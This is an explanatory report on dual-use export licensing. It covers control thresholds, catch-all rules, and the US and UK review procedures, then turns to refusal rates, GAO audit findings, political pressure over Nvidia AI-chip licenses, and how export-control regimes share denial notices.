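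List drafters have some defenses against such designs. Every 18 months, builders must reconfirm the accuracy of lathes and milling machines that miss the nuclear threshold by 2 micrometers or less, in case the model has improved. For frequency changers, the list also controls software and encryption keys specially designed to raise an unlisted device to the listed performance, so an exporter who can sell the slower device freely still needs a license for the key that unlocks it.

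The other weakness of thresholds is that they can become outdated. Those for maraging steel and glass-lined vessels can stand for many years because these products change slowly, but computers improved so quickly that governments had to keep raising the limit. In the 1990s they measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Starting in 1996, the United States required a license to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a military user in a group of countries that included China and Russia. The limit for civilian users was 7,000 MTOPS. By 1999 a desktop computer, Apple's Power Mac G4, exceeded the lower limit, and Apple advertised this.

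The government announced in July 1999 that it would raise the military limit to 6,500 MTOPS, and then raised it to 12,500 and 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002. The last figure was 95 times the limit of six years earlier. Processors became perhaps ten or twenty times faster in that period, so Washington was relaxing the control as well as updating it. Congress had slowed the updates with a 1997 law that required the president to notify it and wait 180 days before a higher limit took effect. It shortened the wait to 60 days in 2000.

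A computer's speed had also become a poor guide to what its buyer could do, because buyers could link many ordinary computers into a powerful cluster. In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which gives more weight to the vector processors typical of supercomputers. The limit still became outdated and had to be raised, from 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of calculations per second) to 70 by 2023.

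AI chips resemble computers more than steel in this respect. The Export Control Joint Unit announced in 2025 that it would amend the technical parameters of Britain's control on the chips most suitable for training AI. The American rules rely on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing speed, and any limit set in TPP will need similar updates. An AI agreement with a fixed computing threshold would cover more and more ordinary equipment unless it included a quick way to revise the threshold.

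### Catch-all controls

A vessel of exactly 100 liters is off the list, but it can still be used to make chemical weapons. Catch-all controls cover such items based on their suspected use. The Nuclear Suppliers Group asks governments to have such a rule for items that "are or may be intended" for use in connection with a nuclear explosive activity. Many countries also apply catch-all controls to chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and military uses in countries under an arms embargo.

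The rules differ in how much an exporter has to know before it needs a license. Under Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation, an exporter needs a license once the national authority has informed it that an unlisted item is or may be intended for one of the prohibited uses. An exporter that is itself aware of such a use must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a license. Member states may also require a license when the exporter only suspects such a use. A May 2026 notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) shows that the Czech Republic requires one if exporters have "grounds for suspecting" a prohibited use. Bulgaria's rule, in the same notice, refers back to the conditions in the EU regulation. A Czech company with doubts about a customer could therefore have to apply for a license when a Bulgarian competitor with the same doubts would not.

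British law also requires a license for an unlisted item if the exporter suspects that it may be used for weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Britain widened its separate military end-use control, which now covers unlisted items for the armed forces, police or security services of embargoed destinations, or for organizations acting on their behalf.

A rule based on knowledge can give exporters a reason not to ask questions. To prevent this, American regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, which officials may infer from a person's "willful avoidance of facts". For example, a salesperson who notices that a bakery has ordered laboratory pumps cannot safely ignore the mismatch.

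An officer can confirm the volume of a vessel from a drawing, but has no test procedure for deciding whether to suspect a buyer. Whether the buyer's explanation is believable depends on what the officer knows about the buyer, and two competent officers may disagree. Exporters find this judgment difficult too. The UK Government considers the military end-use control one of its more complex licensing rules, and a review completed in 2025 recommended more guidance for the companies most affected by it.

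These controls nevertheless account for a large share of the British office's refusals. In 2025 the military end-use catch-all was a reason for 194 of the 508 refusals of standard individual licenses, or 38 percent, and the catch-all for weapons of mass destruction was a reason for 34. The military figure was 447 in 2023 and 296 in 2024. The wider military control had been in place since 2022, so the decline probably reflects changes in the applications and in how the office judged them more than any change in the rule.

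Governments often have information about a buyer that a company cannot obtain, so ECJU lets exporters ask whether it has concerns about a named organization or person. It completed 9,827 of these inquiries in 2025 and sent 1,085 letters expressing concern, about one for every nine inquiries. The letters recommend that the exporter apply for a license even though the product is not on any list, but they do not prohibit the sale.

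## Deciding a license application

Suppose an American manufacturer has an order from a pesticide maker in Vietnam for the 250-liter glass-lined reaction vessel described earlier. The sale needs a license, and officials have to decide whether the buyer will really use the vessel to make pesticides. A British manufacturer competing for the same order would need a license too. The American application can involve four departments and several levels of appeal, with a legal deadline for each step, while the British application stays within ECJU, which works to targets rather than legal deadlines. Both governments approve most applications, and in both systems officials have to do more to refuse a license than to grant one.

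### The American procedure

The American deadlines come from BIS's *Procedures for processing license applications*, a section of the export regulations. BIS has nine calendar days for a first review, counted from when it enters the application in its electronic system. An officer confirms the classification, asks for any missing documents and returns the application if the sale needs no license. BIS can also approve the application at this stage or notify the exporter that it intends to refuse it. Otherwise, it sends the file and its own analysis to the Defense, Energy and State Departments at the same time.

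The three departments have 30 days to recommend approving the application, with or without conditions, or refusing it. They can discuss the vessel in the Shield, an interagency group for chemical and biological items that the State Department chairs. Similar groups cover missile technology, nuclear items, remote-sensing satellites and firearms. A department that recommends refusal must give its reasons and cite the statute and the regulation behind them. If a department does not answer within 30 days, BIS treats it as having no objection.

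When the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee. According to *Export Controls* (2025), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, Commerce, State, Defense and Energy have representatives on the committee, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA take part without a vote. The exporter can appear in person to provide information. The commerce secretary appoints the chair, who considers the departments' recommendations and decides the case.

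A department that loses can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, but only through an official whose post requires Senate confirmation. The committee decides by majority vote. The head of a dissenting department can then appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, where the secretaries of the four departments vote, and finally to the president.

| Step | Time allowed | Days since registration |
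|---|---|---|
| BIS's first review | 9 days | 9 |
| Recommendations from the other departments | 30 days | 39 |
| Decision by the chair of the Operating Committee | 14 days | 53 |
| Appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 5 days | 58 |
| That committee's vote | 11 days | 69 |
| Appeal to the Export Administration Review Board | 5 days | 74 |
| The board's vote | 11 days | 85 |
| Appeal to the president | 5 days | 90 |

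The steps add up to 90 days, the time BIS has to settle an application or refer it to the president, who has no deadline.

A few events pause the time limit. The exporter may agree to a delay, for example to renegotiate the sale after BIS has announced that it intends to refuse the license. Officials may also need a pre-license check, in which they check who the buyer is and whether the application is truthful. For the vessel, this could mean a visit to the pesticide plant in Vietnam. Officials must request the check within five days of deciding that they need it and report their analysis within five days, but the rule does not limit how long the check can take. If the buyer or its government prevents the check, officials take that into account in the decision.

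The processing period also pauses while the State Department seeks assurances from the buyer's government, or while BIS consults other governments because a regime or bilateral arrangement requires it. For certain sensitive exports to countries on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, the government must notify Congress 30 days before it issues a license. Satellite launches have their own exemption, because the Defense Department and the National Security Agency must first approve plans for protecting the technology.

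The rule does not provide for automatic approval after 90 days. An exporter whose application takes longer still has no license and cannot ship.

### The British procedure

A British exporter applies to ECJU online. According to the UK Government's annual report for 2025, officials first sort the applications. The Technical Assessment Unit confirms that the vessel belongs under entry 2B350, and a Licensing Intelligence Team does additional checks. The Licensing Unit then reviews the file and consults the advisory departments.

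The main advisers are the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. The Foreign Office considers sanctions, human rights, regional conflict and Britain's treaty obligations. It can ask its country specialists and the embassy in Hanoi for information, and it uses credible reports from the media and nongovernmental organizations. The Ministry of Defence considers whether anyone could use the goods against British or allied forces. The two ministries jointly lead the assessment of the risk that the goods will end up with somebody else.

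Other bodies advise on particular products. The energy department has a role in Britain's policy on chemical and nuclear weapons, so it might well see the application for the vessel. The National Cyber Security Centre advises on sensitive communications and computer technology.

If an adviser recommends refusal, the advisory departments and the business department hold a meeting. No meeting is needed if nobody objects. The business secretary is legally responsible for the decision, and the published procedure does not include higher committees like those in Washington.

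ECJU aims to complete 70 percent of standard applications within 20 working days and 99 percent within 60, although it missed both targets in 2025. Sixty working days is 12 weeks, which is close to the American 90-day limit. Like BIS, ECJU does not count time spent waiting for information from the exporter.

An exporter can appeal a refusal. A senior official who had no part in the original decision examines the case afresh, including any new information. ECJU finalized 91 appeals in 2025, and the exporter won four. Results in the previous two years were similar. Either the first decisions were mostly sound or exporters seldom had new evidence that would change an official's mind, but the figures do not show which.

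### What the officers consider

British officials assess every application against eight Strategic Export Licensing Criteria, which the government announced to Parliament in December 2021. Some criteria require the government to refuse a license if there is a "clear risk" of a particular harm, while others only list factors it must consider. The table shows how often the government cited each criterion in its 508 refusals of standard licenses in 2025. It can cite several criteria for one refusal, and the figures exclude the catch-all controls, which it counts separately.

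| Criterion | Effect on the decision | Refusals citing it, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. International obligations, embargoes and national measures | Must refuse if a license would be inconsistent with them | 74 for arms embargoes, 5 for national measures |
| 2. Repression and violations of the laws of war | Must refuse if there is a clear risk | 35 |
| 3. Peace and security inside the recipient country | Must refuse if there is a clear risk | 1 |
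| 4. Peace and security more widely | Must refuse if there is a clear risk | 45 |
| 5. Security of Britain and its allies | Takes the risk into account | 113 |
| 6. The buyer country's conduct | Must refuse if there is a clear risk of terrorism or organized crime, otherwise takes its record into account | 1 |
| 7. Diversion | Takes the risk into account | 437 |
| 8. The recipient country's economy and development | Takes the effect into account | 0 |

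Officials cited diversion in 86 percent of refusals, more often than any other reason. Goods are diverted when they reach someone other than the approved buyer, or when the buyer uses them for an undesirable purpose. Criterion 7, which covers diversion, is among the criteria that leave the most to officials' judgment. It lists considerations such as whether the recipient country has the technical ability to use the item, whether its export controls work, and whether someone could copy the item, but it does not set a level of risk at which officials must refuse.

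American regulations set a review policy for each reason for control and each group of countries. These policies range from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial, so an officer may start from a different assumption for a buyer in Vietnam than for one in a country under embargo.

Much of the work in both countries concerns the buyer. BIS screens the names on an application against its internal watch lists. It also publishes an Entity List of foreign parties it considers a security risk, and added 465 names to it in 2023. For some buyers, BIS staff write a "bona fides" report, which assesses the risk that the buyer will misuse the goods or pass them on. A pesticide maker with a known factory, long-standing customers and a website that matches its order is easy to assess, unlike a trading company that registered three months ago and gives a hotel as its address.

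The stated use also has to fit the product and the quantity. A pesticide maker has an obvious need for a corrosion-resistant vessel, but if a small company ordered forty, an officer would want to know why.

Officers also look at earlier decisions. Defense Department officials told GAO that they search past licenses for precedents when reviewing new applications. If BIS had licensed a similar vessel to the same company two years earlier on condition that the vessel stay at one plant, a reviewer would probably ask for the same condition again. Refusals by other governments are also precedents, and regime members are supposed to share them.

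Intelligence can change a decision that looks straightforward from the application. The vessel, the contract and the factory may all be genuine, but an agency may know that the owner's brother buys equipment for a weapons program. The exporter usually can't see such information and so can't rebut it, which may be one reason so few British appeals succeed.

### Licenses, conditions and exemptions

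American officials can approve an application, refuse it or return it without action. They return applications that contain errors or lack information. The exporter can correct the application and resubmit it, but BIS treats it as new and restarts the review period.

In Britain, ECJU issued 10,414 standard licenses in 2025. Another 1,226 applications ended because the exporter withdrew them or officials stopped work on them, for example when the exporter did not provide information they needed.

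A British standard license names the goods, the recipient and the maximum quantity, and it is generally valid for two years. The government can revoke it if circumstances in the recipient country change or new sanctions come into force. It revoked four in 2025, all on grounds of peace and security.

An approval can come with conditions. A license for the vessel might forbid the Vietnamese company from reselling it, or limit its use to named products. Conditions let officials approve a sale that they would otherwise refuse, and American reviewers told GAO that they put considerable effort into writing them. The reviewers often add conditions to licenses for exporting certain technologies to China, or to countries that make aerospace components for China. A condition is useful only if BIS keeps it in the final license and someone later checks that the buyer complies.

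Governments also exempt routine trade from individual review. Britain publishes open general licenses, which allow any exporter who registers online and follows the terms to send specified items to specified destinations. One license covers most dual-use items going to Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, Liechtenstein and the United States. Others cover low-value shipments, goods returning to their owners after repair, and encryption products under development. Britain had 72 general licenses in force in 2025, and exporters registered to use them about 1,590 times, according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026). American license exceptions, such as the one for intrusion software, have the same purpose.

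The open individual license falls between the two kinds. It is issued to one company, generally lasts five years and covers repeated shipments to approved destinations without a fixed quantity. ECJU issued 247 of these in 2025 and rejected 44 applications, usually because it wanted to examine the sales one by one. A rejected company can still apply for standard licenses, so it has no formal right of appeal.

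General licenses also let a government change its policy toward a country without reopening individual cases. In February 2025 Britain removed Rwanda from four general licenses for military goods. Exporters who had relied on them then needed individual approval for the same sales.

When officials decide in advance that a type of product is safe to send to a type of destination, the main risk is that they won't learn about an unusual buyer until after the goods have left. In return, they have more time for difficult cases. An office that had to license every shipment of encryption software to Canada would have less time to examine a buyer in Vietnam.

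### How often governments refuse

BIS refused 2 percent of 37,943 applications in fiscal 2023, or roughly 760, according to *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025), a Reuters story on the website Marine Link. Britain's Export Control Joint Unit reports 501 refusals among 10,921 decisions on standard export licenses in 2025, or about 5 percent. The British rate was 4 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

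The difference between the countries is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The British 5 percent is a share of licenses issued, refused or revoked. It leaves out applications that exporters withdrew and those for products that needed no license. Counting all 15,010 completed applications lowers the rate to 3.3 percent. The UK Government's annual report, which includes products that needed no license and adds two smaller license types, gives 3.6 percent. The American 2 percent appears to be a share of all applications that BIS processed. The British figures also include arms, most of which the State Department licenses in the United States.

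Britain now refuses more export license applications than it used to. From 2008 to 2024 it issued an average of 12,405 standard licenses a year and refused 304, a refusal rate of about 2.4 percent. Since 2023 it has refused at least 500 a year. The Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU) attributes part of the rise to the expansion of the military end-use control in May 2022, mainly the decision to apply it to China. ECJU still issued 622 licenses for permanent exports to China in 2025, second only to the United States, with 637.

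A country can have a low refusal rate and still review applications strictly. Exporters seldom spend weeks on an application that they expect to be refused, and in Britain they can ask about a buyer before they apply. Officials may also approve a doubtful application with a condition, or wait until the exporter gives up. General licenses raise the refusal rate, because they remove the easiest approvals and leave a larger share of difficult cases. Refusals would therefore be a weak measure of how seriously a country was applying an AI agreement, since two countries with the same rate could differ greatly in what they discouraged and what they exempted from review.

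### Missing reports and deleted conditions

GAO interviewed officials at Commerce, Defense, Energy and State for its June 2025 report. It concluded that poor information sharing and limited consultation "compromise the integrity" of US license reviews.

Reviewers may not see BIS's bona fides reports on foreign buyers. BIS stores these on a classified website that only a few people at the Defense and Energy Departments can open, and new users have to wait for permission. Reviewers receive the applications through a separate classified system run by the Defense Department, and BIS does not upload the reports there. Energy officials told GAO that they do not always know when a report exists. A reviewer could therefore have the drawings of the vessel and the buyer's statement about pesticides, but not BIS's assessment of the buyer.

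Some reviewers recommended refusal to get more information about an application. The disagreement sent the case to dispute resolution, where BIS shares more information with everyone involved. Officials acknowledged to GAO that this practice could waste resources and lengthen the process.

The deadlines help explain why they did it. A reviewer has ten days to tell BIS that information is missing, but someone who doesn't know about a report is unlikely to ask for it. A reviewer who has not responded after 30 days is treated as consenting, so one with doubts may find it safer to object than to let the application through. GAO does not give a figure for how often this happened, so it is unclear how many of the recorded disagreements were about the export itself.

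BIS accepted that no single system contains everything reviewers need. It told GAO that it could improve access by letting its system transfer documents to the Defense Department's, and by creating a classified portal open to all reviewers. It also said the Defense Department would have to make any changes to the shared system. BIS's 2025 budget request had included $3.5 million to begin modernizing its computer systems.

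The second problem arose after the departments had agreed. The Defense Department identified seven licenses from which it said BIS had removed conditions approved by the Operating Committee. The buyers were in China, India, Singapore, Ukraine and other countries. BIS had not consulted the departments that wanted the conditions. Defense officials discovered the changes only when they looked up the old licenses as precedents for new applications.

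BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of the seven and said it had in fact imposed conditions on the other two. It explained that in three of the five cases the conditions repeated assurances the exporter had already given, and in two they concerned items or uses that were not part of the sale. BIS relied on a memorandum it had sent to the departments in November 2014. The memorandum was meant to keep licenses free of conditions that merely repeated the regulations, because such conditions had confused some exporters.

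This explanation is plausible for some of the conditions, since a license full of repetition is harder to follow, but it does not explain why BIS failed to ask the other departments. A condition that looks redundant to a licensing officer may have been the reason another department agreed to the sale. Defense officials said the leaders of both agencies had agreed that the memorandum did not permit BIS to act alone. They also called the memorandum outdated and were unsure whether the other departments had ever accepted it.

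Seven licenses are few compared with the tens of thousands of applications BIS handles each year, but the Defense Department came across them during other work, so there may be more. BIS said it had agreed in 2023 to stop removing such conditions and to send them to dispute resolution instead. GAO doubted this would be enough because, according to the Defense Department, all seven cases had already been through dispute resolution. The Commerce Department accepted GAO's recommendations to give reviewers all relevant information, consult them before changing conditions and agree on new written guidance.

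### Officers and their political superiors

Licensing officers work within policies that politicians set. Britain publishes much of that policy in its licensing criteria, which a company can read before it applies. Parliament can also hold ministers to the criteria, and in September 2025 a committee questioned three ministers about arms exports to Israel.

Ministers still decide what the criteria mean in the most sensitive cases. In September 2024 the British government suspended exports to the Israeli armed forces that might be used in violation of the laws of war, which left licensing officers little to decide on later applications for such equipment. The criteria also allow the government to refuse a license for a reason they do not list, in exceptional circumstances, if the export could seriously harm Britain's international relations. They do not allow it to approve an export despite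 a clear risk of repression, so the published text limits ministers' power to approve exports more than their power to refuse them.

Officers have more freedom in ordinary cases, where they have to estimate risks such as diversion. The UK Government reports that ECJU is introducing standard procedures for all teams that process standard licenses, partly so that different officers and departments reach consistent decisions.

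In the United States, recent reports describe senior officials controlling licensing much more directly. In August 2025, Marine Link reported that thousands of applications were stalled, including some for exports to China. Unnamed sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, who had become head of BIS that March, urged staff to limit their contact with companies, and that staff had difficulty getting his office's approval to attend meetings with other agencies. Nvidia said on July 14 that the government had assured it of licenses to sell its H20 AI chip in China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the sales would be allowed, but two weeks later BIS had reportedly issued none of the licenses.

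It is hard to tell how much of this was a deliberate hold. The same sources also blamed resignations and general disorder, and a trade consultant reported delays for sensors and radars going to Latin America, where a China policy would not apply. Imran Khalid's commentary *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) cites a US-China Business Council survey from a year later, August 2026, in which many companies still reported long delays for China licenses. Of these companies, 82 percent said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. The council represents companies that want to sell to China, so its survey is better evidence of lost business than of whether the delays were justified.

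Reports from November 2026 describe pressure in the opposite direction. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes an investigation by the news site The Information. Three people familiar with the matter said that Kessler had pushed staff to speed up approvals of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, for China. Two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. These accounts are anonymous, but other reports are consistent with them. *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* (Robbins, Schmitz and Larson, 2026) reports that the department cleared Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite security concerns from cabinet officials and intelligence agencies. *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (CNA, 2026) attributes that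 figure, which covers six months, to a committee of the House of Representatives.

The American procedure leaves room for pressure both to delay licenses and to approve them. Departments can appeal a decision, but an exporter whose application is on hold has no decision to challenge, and does not receive a license just because the 90-day limit has passed. When BIS wants to approve a sale, a dispute goes first to a committee chair whom the commerce secretary appoints. An objecting department then has five days to find a sufficiently senior official willing to appeal. President Trump had approved H200 sales to China in December 2025, so a department that objected to the policy itself would have had little reason to appeal to the White House. Stanciuc does not report whether any department appealed.

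The officers who examine an application probably have a real influence on the outcome in most ordinary cases, such as the export of a glass-lined vessel for a pesticide factory, because few politicians are likely to take an interest. They have much less influence over exports of AI chips to China, because the president and the head of the agency have taken a direct part in those decisions.

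## Keeping decisions in line with those of other governments

If BIS refuses a license for the glass-lined vessel, the buyer in Vietnam can order the same vessel from the British manufacturer. ECJU would then assess the sale for itself and could approve it. Regime members try to prevent such mismatches by reporting refusals to each other in denial notices. Members of the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group have also promised to consult the government that refused an export before approving the same export themselves. Officials from different countries also meet, compare cases and use shared questions and forms, which may lead them to similar decisions even where no rule requires it.

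### What members owe each other after a refusal

The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) contain a precise version of the no-undercut rule. If one participant has refused an export, another may license an "essentially identical" one only after consulting the government that refused. For chemicals and biological agents, "essentially identical" means the same substance or organism. For equipment, it means the same or similar specifications and performance, and the same consignee (recipient). The duty to consult lasts until the refusal expires or the government withdraws it, but the guidelines do not specify how long a refusal stays valid. The Australia Group's membership criteria require governments that want to join to set up a system for denial notices.

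The rule does not cover refusals under catch-all controls. The group only encourages participants to exchange information about those refusals. The Nuclear Suppliers Group does the same in its dual-use guidelines, which the International Atomic Energy Agency published in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019). This is a large gap, because Britain bases a large share of its refusals on its catch-all for military end uses, and other governments may know little about many of those cases.

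The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted its no-undercut rule for dual-use items in Warsaw in 1992. The group's own account, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), describes procedures for notifying other participants of refused exports and for ensuring that no participant approves such an export without first consulting the government that issued the notice. It gives no deadline for sending notices and doesn't specify how long they remain in effect.

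The Wassenaar Arrangement sets deadlines for reporting refused exports but does not require governments to consult each other. Its *Guidelines & Procedures, including the Initial Elements* (2011) divide the dual-use list into ordinary items, a Sensitive List and a Very Sensitive List. A government that refuses an export of an item on either of the last two lists should report each refusal to the other participants, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60. It reports refusals for ordinary items as totals, twice a year. Both duties apply only to exports to countries outside the Arrangement, and only if the refusal is relevant to the Arrangement's purposes.

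A participant may approve an export that another has refused. If the item is on one of the shorter lists and the refusal is less than three years old, the approving government must notify all the others, again preferably within 30 days and no later than 60. In December 1999, the United States proposed replacing this rule with a ban on exports that another participant had already refused. Grimmett writes that Russian and Ukrainian delegates reportedly blocked the proposal.

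| | Nuclear Suppliers Group, dual-use items | Australia Group | Wassenaar, sensitive items | Wassenaar, other dual-use items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a refusal | None published | None published | 60 days, preferably 30 | Totals twice a year |
| How long a refusal counts | No published period | Until it expires or the government withdraws it | 3 years | No rule |
| Before approving the same export | Consult the government that refused | Consult the government that refused | No duty | No duty |
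| After approving it | No published duty | No published duty | Notify all participants within 60 days, preferably 30 | No duty |

### One buyer and three orders

Suppose a trading company in Vietnam orders three products from American manufacturers: the glass-lined vessel, a precise lathe from the nuclear list and a sonar system from Wassenaar's Sensitive List. BIS refuses all three on March 1 because it suspects the company will pass them to a weapons program. The company then places the same orders in Britain.

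Under the Australia Group's rule, ECJU has to consult the American government before licensing the vessel. American officials can explain why they suspect the company, to the extent they are willing to share intelligence, and ECJU may still approve the sale. The same procedure applies to the lathe under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule. In both cases, ECJU can consult only if it knows about the refusal, and neither group has published a deadline for reporting refusals.

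The United States has until April 30 to send notice that BIS refused to license the sonar system, so ECJU may not yet know of the refusal if it approves the sale on April 10. Even if ECJU does know, it has no duty to contact the United States first. Britain must report its approval by June 9, 100 days after the American refusal, and by then the sonar system could be in Vietnam. The report would allow the United States to protest and to watch the buyer more closely, but not to stop the sale.

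Governments would learn even less about each other's refusals of ordinary Wassenaar items. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002), a review of the regimes for the US Congress, classed about 76 percent of the items on the dual-use list as ordinary. At that time governments had 90 days after each six-month period to report their total refusals, so Britain might not learn of an early January refusal until late September. The suggested contents of these reports are the destination country, the list entry, a short description, the number of licenses and units, and the reason for refusal. They don't include the buyer's name. ECJU might learn that the United States had refused to license a machine tool for Vietnam, but not that the company now applying in Britain was the one the United States had turned down. Notices for sensitive items, by contrast, should name the buyer, any intermediaries and the stated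 use.

The trading company could also order the vessel through a new firm at another address. Because the consignee would be different, the order would no longer meet the Australia Group's definition of an essentially identical export. An officer who recognized the connection from experience could still call Washington, but the rule would not require it.

### The European Union's binding version

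Article 16 of the European Union's dual-use regulation requires a licensing office to check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical transaction and, if so, to consult that state before approving the export. If the office then approves the export, it must notify the other member states and the Commission and explain its decision. The duty to consult also covers refusals under the regulation's catch-all controls. Member states must also review their refusals within three years and withdraw, amend or renew them.

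EU licensing offices share refusals through a secure electronic system that the European Commission runs, so an officer in Portugal can find out that Poland has refused a licence for exports to a particular buyer. Officials from every member state also sit on the Dual-Use Coordination Group, which the Commission chairs, and can raise any question there about how to apply the EU's dual-use regulation.

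Even under these rules, the decision remains Lisbon's, and it may approve the sale after hearing Warsaw's reasons. But it has to justify doing so to 26 other governments, which probably makes officials reluctant to approve a doubtful sale that another member state has refused.

### Meetings, questions and forms

Most applications have no earlier refusal to compare them with, so similar decisions depend on whether officers in different countries look for the same warning signs and weigh them roughly alike. Each regime holds meetings that could help them do this.

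The Wassenaar Arrangement has a Licensing and Enforcement Officers Meeting, which Canada was due to continue chairing in 2025. According to the Arrangement's statement on 2024, participants shared their experience of licensing and enforcement that year. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a similar meeting of experts, which reports to the annual plenary.

The Australia Group holds more specialized meetings. Brockmann describes an Information Exchange, where governments present assessments of particular countries and of trends in illicit purchasing, and an Enforcement Exchange for customs officers, prosecutors and intelligence officers. Brockmann considers the presentations of actual cases at the Enforcement Exchange particularly valuable. An officer who has heard how a front company obtained pumps in one country is more likely to recognize the same pattern in a license application at home.

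Wassenaar participants have also written down much of what they consider good practice. Their *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) contains 25 papers on subjects such as catch-all controls, transfers of technical data and companies' internal compliance programs. One paper, adopted in 1998 and later amended, helps officials judge whether a country is acquiring more weapons than is safe for its region. It consists mainly of questions, such as whether the quantities exceed the country's likely needs and whether its neighbors would feel threatened. It does not rank the questions, and it leaves the decision to each government, so two officers could agree on every fact and still disagree about the license.

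Another paper, on enforcement, recommends that governments keep lists of suspicious buyers, confirm who the end user is before issuing a license, and check where necessary that the goods have arrived. It encourages enforcement officials to stay in formal and informal contact with their counterparts abroad, and suggests that governments share information on license denials. Like the other papers, it is not binding.

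The regimes have also made some paperwork more uniform. Australia Group participants follow an agreed approach to end-user undertakings, the promises a buyer makes about how it will use the goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines call for a statement of the goods' use and location and an assurance that the buyer will not use them for nuclear explosives. Both groups list an earlier refusal to the same end user among the factors officials should consider, so a refusal can influence a later decision even if the new order is for a different product and the no-undercut rule does not apply.

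Governments outside the regimes get some of this knowledge through training. The chair of the Nuclear Suppliers Group regularly speaks at an export control seminar in Tokyo for Asian officials, and the group held an event for African governments alongside its 2025 plenary in Cape Town. The United States and the EU also fund courses for foreign licensing and customs officers.

### How contact could become habit

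In *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997), the American international lawyer Harold Koh offers one explanation of why such contact might matter. Koh argues that governments usually keep commitments that nobody can force them to keep because of a "transnational legal process". Governments and other parties deal with one another over a problem, which makes them interpret the rule that applies to it. After enough of these encounters, the interpretation becomes part of each country's own laws and routines, and officials follow it because that is how their office works.

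The process might begin when a British licensing officer calls Washington about the vessel to discuss whether the British order is essentially identical to the American one. The two governments agree that a 240-liter vessel is close enough to a 250-liter one. ECJU then adds a search for foreign refusals to its checklist, with a note on how to treat small differences in size. An officer who joins five years later does the search without having read the Australia Group's guidelines.

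In *Transgovernmental Networks and Nonproliferation* (2006), the political scientist Michael Lipson similarly treated the export control regimes as networks in which officials below the level of ministers deal directly with their counterparts in other governments. This fits the regimes well, since they have little central staff and no power to punish members. If the networks work, licensing officers have reason to answer their foreign colleagues' questions and take their refusals seriously, because they care about those colleagues' opinions and will need their help again.

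Governments in the regimes may instead act alike because they wanted similar things to begin with, or because the United States pressed them to. The Australia Group's record of agreeing on list changes fits both this explanation and Koh's, because its officials meet regularly but its members also have more in common politically than those of other regimes. Stronger evidence for Koh's process would be officials keeping a commitment when it was inconvenient, or offices with different starting points gradually coming to decide similar cases the same way.

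### Late, missing and informal refusals

In 2002, GAO examined whether members sent the notices they had promised, and the results were poor. Between 45 and 65 percent of the members of each regime had never reported refusing an export license. Three countries, including the United States, accounted for 66 percent of the 951 notices across four regimes. Wassenaar participants sent their notices on time in only about 36 percent of cases. The 36 percent figure is less certain than the others, because the Wassenaar secretariat objected that it was still entering notices into a new database and that any analysis before early 2003 would be flawed.

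A country can report no refusals without breaking its promise. Some governments receive few applications for controlled items and may have had nothing to refuse. Others, including Australia, France and Japan, informally discouraged companies from applying when they expected to refuse. The company dropped the sale, the government had no refusal to report, and the buyer could try another country whose government had received no warning. Britain's present system could have the same effect, because if an exporter gives up an order after ECJU expresses concern about the buyer, there is no refusal to report.

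The American record is harder to explain by habit. The United States reported more refusals than most members and pressed others to strengthen the regimes, but from 1996 it did not tell the Australia Group about 27 refusals of items on the group's lists. The buyers were in countries such as China, India and Syria, and 15 of the refusals involved chemicals that could be used to make ingredients of toxic weapons. The State Department argued that it had no duty to report them because the government had refused the licenses for reasons other than chemical and biological weapons. Officials at the group's secretariat disagreed and told GAO that members should report every refusal of a listed item.

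After more than a decade of meetings, the group's secretariat and one of its most active members still interpreted a basic commitment differently. They apparently had not noticed the disagreement until GAO, Congress's auditor, asked about it. GAO's questions also led BIS officials to recommend in August 2002 that the United States report refusals when it first notified the exporter, without waiting for appeals to end. This partly supports Koh's theory, which allows that domestic institutions can enforce an international promise, but the pressure came from GAO and not from the network of licensing officials.

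The delay was partly due to technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had used an electronic system since about 1993 and distributed notices in two days on average, while the Australia Group sent out paper copies weekly. When GAO asked the State Department for records of refusals, officials found those in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's system within minutes but took six months to produce the Australia Group's, partly because they had to search drawers of files. These figures are 24 years old and do not show how quickly governments report today. Informal refusals and disputes about what must be reported are less likely than these delays to have disappeared, because better software does not resolve them.

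The State Department replied that GAO had found no shortcomings "of nonproliferation significance". GAO could not establish how often a missing notice had led to a dangerous sale, because it had no access to other governments' licensing data and Wassenaar was the only regime that collected information on approvals.

### Common rules and different answers

The missing information on approvals also makes it hard to judge whether the no-undercut rule works. A breach occurs when one government refuses an export and another approves it without consultation, so finding one requires seeing both decisions. Wassenaar participants report approvals of sensitive items only as totals, twice a year, and American officials told GAO that these were too general to reveal undercutting. In May 2002 the United States proposed that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group also report approvals, but others worried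 about companies' commercial secrets. One State Department official said such reports were unnecessary because members policed themselves and the policy rested on trust.

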